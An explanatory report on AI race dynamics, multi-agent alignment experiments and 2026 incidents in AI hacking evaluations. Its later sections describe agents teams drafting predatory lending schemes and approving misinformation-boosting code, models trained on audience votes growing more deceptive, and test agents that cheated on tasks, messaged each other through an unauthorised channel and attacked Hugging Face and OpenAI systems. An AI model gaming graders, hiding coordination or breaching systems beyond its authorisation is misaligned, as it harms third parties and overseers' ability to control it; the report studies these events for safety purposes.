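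When a lone racer's risk is 20%, racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The only stable result is a mutual race, although both states would be better off holding back. At a risk of 25%, racing alone yields 0.75, the same as mutual restraint, and above that level restraint becomes stable. This threshold is higher if the states fear each other more. If a rival's safe win were worth nothing, mutual restraint would yield only 0.5, and the lone racer's risk would have to exceed 50% before restraint became stable.

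In the trust dilemma, an agreement has to reassure each state that its rival will hold back. By holding back, a state gains 0.05 if its rival does too and loses 0.10 if the rival races, so it should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the rival will. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also has to penalize cheating, because a state that trusts its rival still gains by cheating.

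Suppose both states return to racing if one is caught cheating. If the chance of detection is d, the expected value of cheating is 0.80 − 0.35d, which falls below 0.75 once d exceeds about 14%. Such a low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because the gain from cheating is small and the penalty is large. If a lone racer ran no risk of disaster, the chance of detection would have to be above 45%. The calculation assumes that the other state discovers the cheating in time to rejoin the race on equal terms.

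### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They adopt two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

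One risk of a race is war. An AI advantage would be decisive only if it overcame nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Rivals might not attack if they did not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing. The leading state could try to hide the project, but this would be very hard at that scale. Rivals might also hold off if they hoped to win themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production, more likely to turn into war.

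The second danger is loss of control, since an AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it. One state could gain such a large lead only if AI improved extremely fast, in which case methods of control might not keep up. Finally, the few people in charge of the system could seize power at home, so if the United States raced to protect democracy, winning could end its own democracy.

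Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the rival races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, compared with two in three in the worked example. They think verification could work even if it is far from perfect because mutual restraint is worth so much more than racing alone.

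That gap is also the weakest part of the argument. The payoff from racing while the other state holds back determines which game they are in, but some of the dangers come from having a rival in the race. A state whose rival had stopped would have more time for safety. It would still face a possible attack and a dangerous concentration of power at home, but whether these outweigh the prize is a matter of judgement. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a rational state would build superintelligence. In their example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, the rational choice is to build.

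### Newer models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that either game is possible. They work at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and study artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build it receives A and the second receives B. If either country cuts safety to go faster, both pay a cost c. A careful country facing a fast one still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

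(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's gain from speeding up alone, which equals the increase in its chance of finishing first multiplied by the advantage of being first. If c is larger than this gain, the countries face a trust dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If AGI could arrive in the next round, a country that cheats has little future punishment to fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, that is a reason to reach an agreement early. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), found that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

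*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two superpowers that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, and assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause, whatever the other does, if losing control would be harmful enough, and both race if the harm would be small. Between these extremes, the two may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the weaker state gambles on overtaking it. A race is hardest to avoid when the two are evenly matched, and a smaller prize for winning leaves more room for a pause. Roussel and colleagues think this room is limited now but growing as more people come to fear a loss of control. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

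States' incentives also depend on whether restraint means halting development or continuing it carefully. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. A state that holds back then gives up only its own chance of winning. If it considers disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Fear of a rival's victory does not change this threshold, but it does mean that a state needs more confidence in its rival before it stops. In the worked example, by contrast, careful development continues and the rival may win. States that dread each other's victory therefore have a reason to prefer an agreement to halt over an agreement to develop carefully.

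Other models are more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A shared catastrophe can fail to deter a state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway, because holding back would not protect it. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer gains by pushing ahead whatever the others do and if all would be better off if everyone held back.

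Dasdan checked his theorems with proof software, so his conclusions follow from his conditions, but no proof can show that real governments meet those conditions. Models of this kind can identify the beliefs that would make an agreement rational, such as the belief that even a lone racer runs a large risk, but they cannot measure the risk or how much a government fears its rival. In the worked example, changing one invented number from 24% to 26% turns one game into the other.

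People's stated preferences are better evidence on this point than another model, though they may not be sincere. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Those are the preferences of people in a trust dilemma. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks any government that takes superintelligence seriously will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake, and will race.

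### Restraint without a government

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow AI development without a government making them. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. When the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows.

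In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. The companies cannot sustain restraint if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and an all-out race is not. Between these thresholds, either is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

Faster safety research lowers both values, so technical work makes restraint easier, but it may not be enough. If the risk grows in proportion to how far AI is ahead of safety, a race can remain stable even when safety research advances at nearly the maximum possible speed of AI progress. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits. Companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier.

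Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough late. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay gives a company that cheats more time to build a lead, and that at intermediate levels of risk, companies hold back only if the delay is short. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models companies that are unsure whether their rival is rational or would never stop. If trust is low enough, both companies race until disaster strikes. Faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

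Armstrong and colleagues found that information about who is ahead makes a race more dangerous in a model where nobody can respond. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that can see whether a rival has slowed down and adjust their own speed. Together, the results suggest that monitoring should reveal whether each side is complying, but as little as possible about how close the competition is.

### Keeping a national lead

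Some strategists want their country to lead in AI rather than depend on a rival's promise, because a state with a lead can protect itself whatever its rival decides. Aschenbrenner thinks that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy and too tempting, because a state that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI, and that they already have a substantial lead in compute, the chips and processing needed to train and run AI models. Export controls on chips could preserve that lead.

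A larger lead could let the leader take more precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues where all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its capability lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.25 leaves a 50% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 lets the leader be completely safe. If a lead of that size is achievable, one careful country could remove the danger without anyone else's consent.

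However, Δ is the gap between the two strongest teams, whatever country they are in. If two American companies are equally advanced, a national lead over China does not reduce the competitive pressure between them. The US government would have to make them slow down, and they would probably object that China was catching up. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Amodei wants democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. These aims conflict whenever taking care slows development.

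A leader that uses its lead to slow down also loses that lead. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a company is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Per unit of its initial profit, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The difference is small, but a company that maximises profit would keep racing. When safety research is far behind, the leader in their model never slows down.

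Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival's spies could steal a model and erase much of the leader's advantage, as Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. If security were good enough to prevent theft, a desperate rival might consider an attack instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than supporters expect.

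These objections apply most strongly to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that a country can keep a general advantage in technology, including chips, without joining such a race. It could also use that advantage in negotiations, since a leader that offers to slow down is giving up something its rival wants.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states restrain each other with threats rather than promises. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. They therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

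Sabotage could begin with spying and move on to hidden interference, such as hackers degrading a model during training. If that failed, a state could openly attack the computers or their power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. Defence would be hard because data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual.

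Hendrycks and colleagues consider deterrence through the threat of sabotage more realistic than a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that a moratorium would prohibit, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Deterrence does not require goodwill. In the worked example, it reduces the payoff from racing alone, and it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma if sabotage were likely enough to succeed.

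The threat works only if states can detect the projects they are supposed to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that stability would require each side to have enough insight into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Unlike a missile launch, a bid for superintelligence may look much like ordinary commercial research until late in the process. A state might therefore strike too late or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining the thresholds and monitoring rival projects have no purely technical solution.

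If hidden sabotage stopped working, a state would have to choose between tolerating the project and attacking it openly. An open attack on a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Sabotage also has a mixed record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea as precedents, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The threat of sabotage or attack would do little about gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any bid for dominance that a rival could recognise and attack.

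Deterrence may also require agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states keep it stable by making clear which actions would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities and not fortifying them. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, because states that want the benefits of more capable AI would have reason to accept verification in exchange for safety from attack.

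In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This strategy is meant to let the country avoid strategic disaster however the race goes.

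## Experiments on aligned AI systems in groups and in competition

The race models assume that a developer can choose to provide safety. Großmann argues that even if every developer did so, individually aligned AI systems might still cause harm when they work together or compete. Researchers have begun to test this claim. It does not depend on his doubts about whether alignment has a fixed target or can be guaranteed, because it assumes systems that already meet an agreed target.

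### Why alignment might not carry over

Even small technical tasks involve choices about what an AI system should be aligned with. Researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a language system deleted its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to judge which was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning. The right answer can also depend on facts nobody knows yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, and a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a very similar one. If daily contact with AI systems makes people more willing to let them act alone, people will also judge later systems by a looser standard.

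Großmann concedes that people need not agree on one set of values. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, which he finds more plausible than searching for the single correct value system. People would still have to agree on what makes a process fair.

Once developers have a target, they would have to show that a system meets it. Computer scientists have proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the networks grow. For systems general enough to run any program, the problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure can give the right answer every time. Passing a finite number of tests does not prove that a system meets the target either, because it may later receive inputs that the tests left out. For sufficiently general systems, a monitor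 also cannot always detect whether an action is about to cause harm.

Despite these worst-case results, a particular system may still be easy to check. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that particular programs will eventually stop, even though no procedure can decide this for every program. Großmann also discusses "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and software that proves how likely the system is to meet that specification. He objects that such a proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses.

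He also concedes that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures add up. A system that gives one harmful answer in ten million and handles a billion requests a day gives a hundred harmful answers a day. How much this matters depends on the failure, since one successful attempt to build a weapon could be a catastrophe, while a hundred pieces of bad advice are a problem for a regulator.

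The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* states that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, such as openness to correction, and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. A single clear case would show that this can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens and whether better training would prevent it.

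### One agent against a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares a single AI agent with an "AI organization", a team of agents that have different roles, communicate and share a goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models. The single agent and every team member ran on the same model, so any difference had to come from how they were organised.

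Ten of the twelve tasks went to a consultancy of AI agents, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and produced a proposal for a client. Each of these tasks was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against companies, so there was a profitable way to do harm. The other two went to a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and coding agents approved each other's contributions. One of the team's tasks was to recommend news articles that would attract many views, from a collection in which false articles tended to attract more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

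For the consultancy, seven AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on both business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, so a low score indicated a departure from the developer's own rules. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs instead of using graders, and measured either views and false articles or costs and missed cases of sepsis, depending on the task.

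With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics across the consultancy tasks, while the organization did better on business value. Part of the ethics lead came from refusals, since the single agent turned down more jobs and a refusal received the top ethics score. Without the refusals, the single agent still led by 2.27 points.

In one scenario, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It noted that its most profitable customers often included poorer households and members of minority communities who kept extending their loans and paying late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed financial education and fairer loans instead, which scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organization proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000, building 18-month refinancing cycles into the loans, and preparing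 paperwork to defend the scheme against regulators. This scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. In a shorter summary under the same title, Shen and colleagues report average scores for this scenario on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent averaged 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, and the organization averaged 0.35 and 0.8.

AI graders might reward cautious language, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave proposals from single agents an average of 0.72 and those from organizations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. People also rated single agents higher, though by a somewhat smaller margin. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid online workers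 rather than specialists in ethics.

### How the constraint got lost

The emails and code suggest two causes. The first is the division of labour. A lone agent saw the whole problem and almost always considered its ethics. In an organization, an agent assigned to make financial projections or search the web did that job, and its instructions did not include the ethical constraint. The second cause is that agents who noticed a problem could not stop it. Their colleagues ignored their emails and then left them out of later ones, and the agents still taking part produced the final proposal.

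A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can matter whether one agent can stop a group's work. Suppose that each of eight agents independently has a 60% chance of refusing a harmful job. A lone agent then refuses 60% of the time. If any one of the eight can stop the work, the group refuses 99.9% of the time. If the others can carry on without those who refuse, the group refuses only when all eight do, which happens 1.7% of the time. The agents are equally well aligned in all three cases. Copies of one model would not judge independently, so the real differences should be smaller. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a LessWrong post about newer Claude models, agents generally took the same actions in the same situations, so if one would do something bad, the rest would too.

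In one run of the news task, the team's documentation described a system that would limit misinformation, but its ranking code put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. False articles made up 88% of the system's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's, and it attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million. Different agents had written the documentation and the code. This looks more like a mix-up than a decision to put profit before honesty, so it is weaker evidence of misaligned aims, though the effect on readers would be the same either way.

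The software team already used an obvious remedy, having agents check each other's work. In another run, a coding agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent did so, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues state that simple forms of review do not close the gap, but give no figures for this. They leave monitoring agents and organization-wide rules to future research. Changing the chain of command made little difference across 90 randomly generated consultancies.

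A better model helped much more. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far organizations differed from single agents with Claude Opus 4.1 and with its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
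| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The ethics gap almost disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. On news recommendation, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Where the ethics gap closed, the organization also lost most of its business advantage. This is partly because the business graders marked down proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one.

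Among the remaining models, Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements. GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, so its organizations did worse at business than a single agent. All five models date from 2025.

Shen and colleagues deliberately claim only that, in some realistic scenarios, a model follows its developer's published rules when working alone but not as part of an organization. The paper is listed at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under the broader title *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, though "can be" would fit the results better than "are". The narrower claim is still enough to show that safety tests on one agent cannot establish that a team of agents is safe.

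This result does not show that fully aligned agents do harm in groups. Großmann himself points out that none of the experiments he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Even a lone agent filled a fifth of its recommendations with false articles, so it plainly was not. How aligned the organizations were also depends on whose intentions count, because they did more of what the client asked but less of what the developer wanted.

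### Conformity and collusion

Other experiments from 2026 tested agents outside a company setting. De Marzo and colleagues, as summarised by Großmann, counted an agent as aligned if it kept its own default opinion. When agents could see what others thought, conformity sometimes drove the whole population to the opposite view. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents spoke could substantially change a group's decision, even with identical models and instructions. Agents may influence each other in similar ways outside the laboratory. During the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

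Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and a private channel. Nobody told the agents to collude, but private conversations could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, and the group then performed worse. Agents that discussed collusion did not always go through with it, so monitoring based only on what agents say will sometimes raise false alarms, and researchers who count only suspicious messages will overstate the danger.

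### Training for customers, votes and attention

In all these experiments, only the models' surroundings changed. Competition can also change the models themselves, because companies will keep training them to do whatever wins. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this on two small models whose weights anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

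For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Neither method rewarded lying, and the instructions told the models to stay truthful. After training, a separate AI model checked 1,024 new messages of each kind for deception and other harms.

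The best-known results are that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that the simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The harms, however, are relative increases from a low starting point. For example, "188.6%" means that disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts.

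The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain came from a version of Llama whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, not 14.0%. The vote gain came from Llama, while the rise in disinformation came from Qwen. The next table pairs results from the same run.

| Setting | Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
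|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, with comments | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, without comments | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, with comments | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, with comments | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, with comments | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

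Some of these results are stronger than others. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou ran the check on the untrained model three times, the results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider spread than the rise itself. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be explained by that kind of variation. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular, so even in this simulation, winning an audience does not always require more falsehood.

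El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar characteristics instead of personality. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect therefore occurs in some settings, but it depends on the model and the audience.

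At least one of the gains carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. But El and Zou trained the models only with simulated customers, who could not check a claim and never suffered from a false one. Real customers might return a phone case that turned out not to be silicone and stop trusting the seller. Some lies do hurt sellers in real markets, and US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices.

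In this experiment, competition made some of the models less aligned, although everyone involved could have wanted honest advertising. This is a different point from the one about teams, where models can remain aligned and still cause harm together. Better technical methods might prevent the loss of alignment, but a company would have to want to use them, and El and Zou note that the harm from deception usually falls on the public. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media, and no company can enforce one on a model that anyone can download.

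### Role-playing a race

Before a crisis, role-play is one of the few ways to study how governments would behave. Experiments with AI agents cannot show this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total.

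Players usually formed four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and a technology company from each country. In every turn, a team chose two policy actions and divided its research effort among different AI projects, and it could keep these choices secret. Facilitators decided the outcomes, often by rolling dice. The teams were working towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and they could also pay for safety research. A team that deployed such an AI rolled dice to find out whether the system was safe.

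Often, several teams reached this level in the final turn. Each then rolled separately, and a single unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If three teams each had an 80% chance of success, all three systems would be safe only 51% of the time. In quite a few other games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader. Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events, and in a few games a state used nuclear weapons.

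Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one team usually broke them. Governments tended to start negotiating near the end, when they had no time to work out how to check compliance. No team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between rivals, and some involved a pause before the most advanced systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement also has to assure each government that it will keep its autonomy if the other side builds those systems first. Otherwise the losing side has a reason to attack even if the winner's AI is perfectly safe.

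The players knew more about AI than most people. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The rest involved existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, insurers and four groups from AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked, or was training to work, in AI development or governance. Even these players did not delay deployment. But they were playing the roles of companies and governments, so their decisions may reflect what people who worry about AI expect a company to do, rather than what a company would do.

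The game's design also pushes players towards a race. It sets victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as implicitly zero-sum. A team that breaks an agreement in the last turn faces no later punishment, while real governments have to live with the consequences. The game also puts both governments in a race from the start, whereas *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

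The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote about the results, partly from memory. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe common patterns instead of counting how the games ended. A 2023 version added policy options for governing advanced AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those games out of their analysis, so their results do not show whether players would have done better with better policies to choose from.

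For these reasons, the games are poor evidence of how likely a war or a broken treaty is. They are more useful as rehearsals, in which negotiators could learn that secret work, stolen models or a last-minute deadline can defeat an agreement that looks sensible, and could try out a remedy for each.

### Whether better training would be enough

Much of the problem looks solvable inside a single organization, because one owner controls all the agents. The owner can repeat the ethical constraints in every subtask, give any agent the power to stop the work, and test the whole team before using it. Opus 4.5 closed most of the gap on two kinds of task, and building it did not require a treaty. Shen and colleagues compare their agents' failures with those of human organizations, where well-meaning people lack information or have the wrong incentives. Companies use audits and internal controls to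 deal with such failures, and some of these should work for AI teams.

But the owner has to want the improvement. The consultancy that exploited poor borrowers scored higher on business, and most of that advantage vanished with the better-behaved model. A bank that looked only at its profits would have preferred the older model. The prospect of punishment changes that calculation. Countrywide Financial, the lender behind that scenario, paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending, a cost that a national government imposed without any international agreement. For harms of this kind, the experiments support domestic law more than a treaty, unless the company can move its agents to a country that does not enforce such rules.

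A developer can train its own agents to cooperate, but it cannot retrain a competitor's agents or change what an owner wants. If a few developers supplied nearly all the world's agents, they could build in common rules, much as OpenAI blocked training on election messages. That would be a form of governance by companies, but it would not cover models that anyone can download and retrain.

Großmann goes further, arguing that aligning a team only moves the problem up a level, because the team then has to deal with other teams, institutions and the public. He is right that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, but it does not follow that every level fails, since institutions made up of imperfect people sometimes produce decent results. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people and institutions will continue to shape what AI does, but replies that institutions also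 adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks. None of these experiments ran long enough, or included enough of society, to test that reply.

The harms that Shen and colleagues measured are far from an existential risk. They were unfair loans, missed diagnoses and false news, all of which people could notice and correct. Gradual disempowerment would require such effects to build up for years, across whole economies, until correction was no longer possible. In the experiments, an organization received one task, delivered one result and never faced the consequences. The results make two steps in that process more believable, namely that groups of agents can violate a constraint that each would respect alone, and that someone may profit when they do. They provide no evidence on whether the harms would become irreversible.

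A closer test would let agents with different owners interact repeatedly, and vary both their training and the rules they operate under. Großmann cites such a proposal by Truong and colleagues (2026) for agents that share computing power or memory. Researchers would measure whether rules, monitoring and penalties keep the agents from using up these resources, and whether the group can recover after a failure.

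## Real incidents involving AI systems in 2026

Those experiments took place in simulations. Between 19 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, each found that AI agents had attacked real systems during safety tests.

All three organisations were measuring how well models can hack. In these tests, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most a model can do. An agent that attacks the wrong computer is therefore doing something close to what its testers asked for, which makes it harder to tell whether the model or the organisation was at fault.

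One way to tell whether the model, the organisation or both caused the harm is to imagine changing one at a time. The model was a cause if a better-behaved one would have done no harm in the same badly run test, and the organisation was a cause if the same model would have done no harm in a well-run test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the agents that attacked it were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates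 AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but it had accidentally given many of them tasks with no permitted solution. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Most already had the right answers, but they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

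Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time soon joined in. One hesitated to harm a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect information and access that might help the group. The argument that power helps with almost any goal predicts this kind of behaviour, although here the goal was only to pass a test.

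Wijk and colleagues treat the attack as a misalignment incident. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes the messages resulted from training agents to work in teams.

OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. They had the service repaired, and the tests resumed. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. Its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions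 and software used in the public ChatGPT.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that Hugging Face needed an emergency response but suffered no major damage, and that a more critical target with weaker security could have fared much worse. OpenAI discovered the attack only after agents had also broken into its research systems and set off an alarm there.

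OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigation covered and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say they disclosed any important redactions. They could not question the main model. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, even though copies of it had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation how the behaviour arose in training and how well the company's safeguards worked.

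### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August and disclosed it on 9 September.

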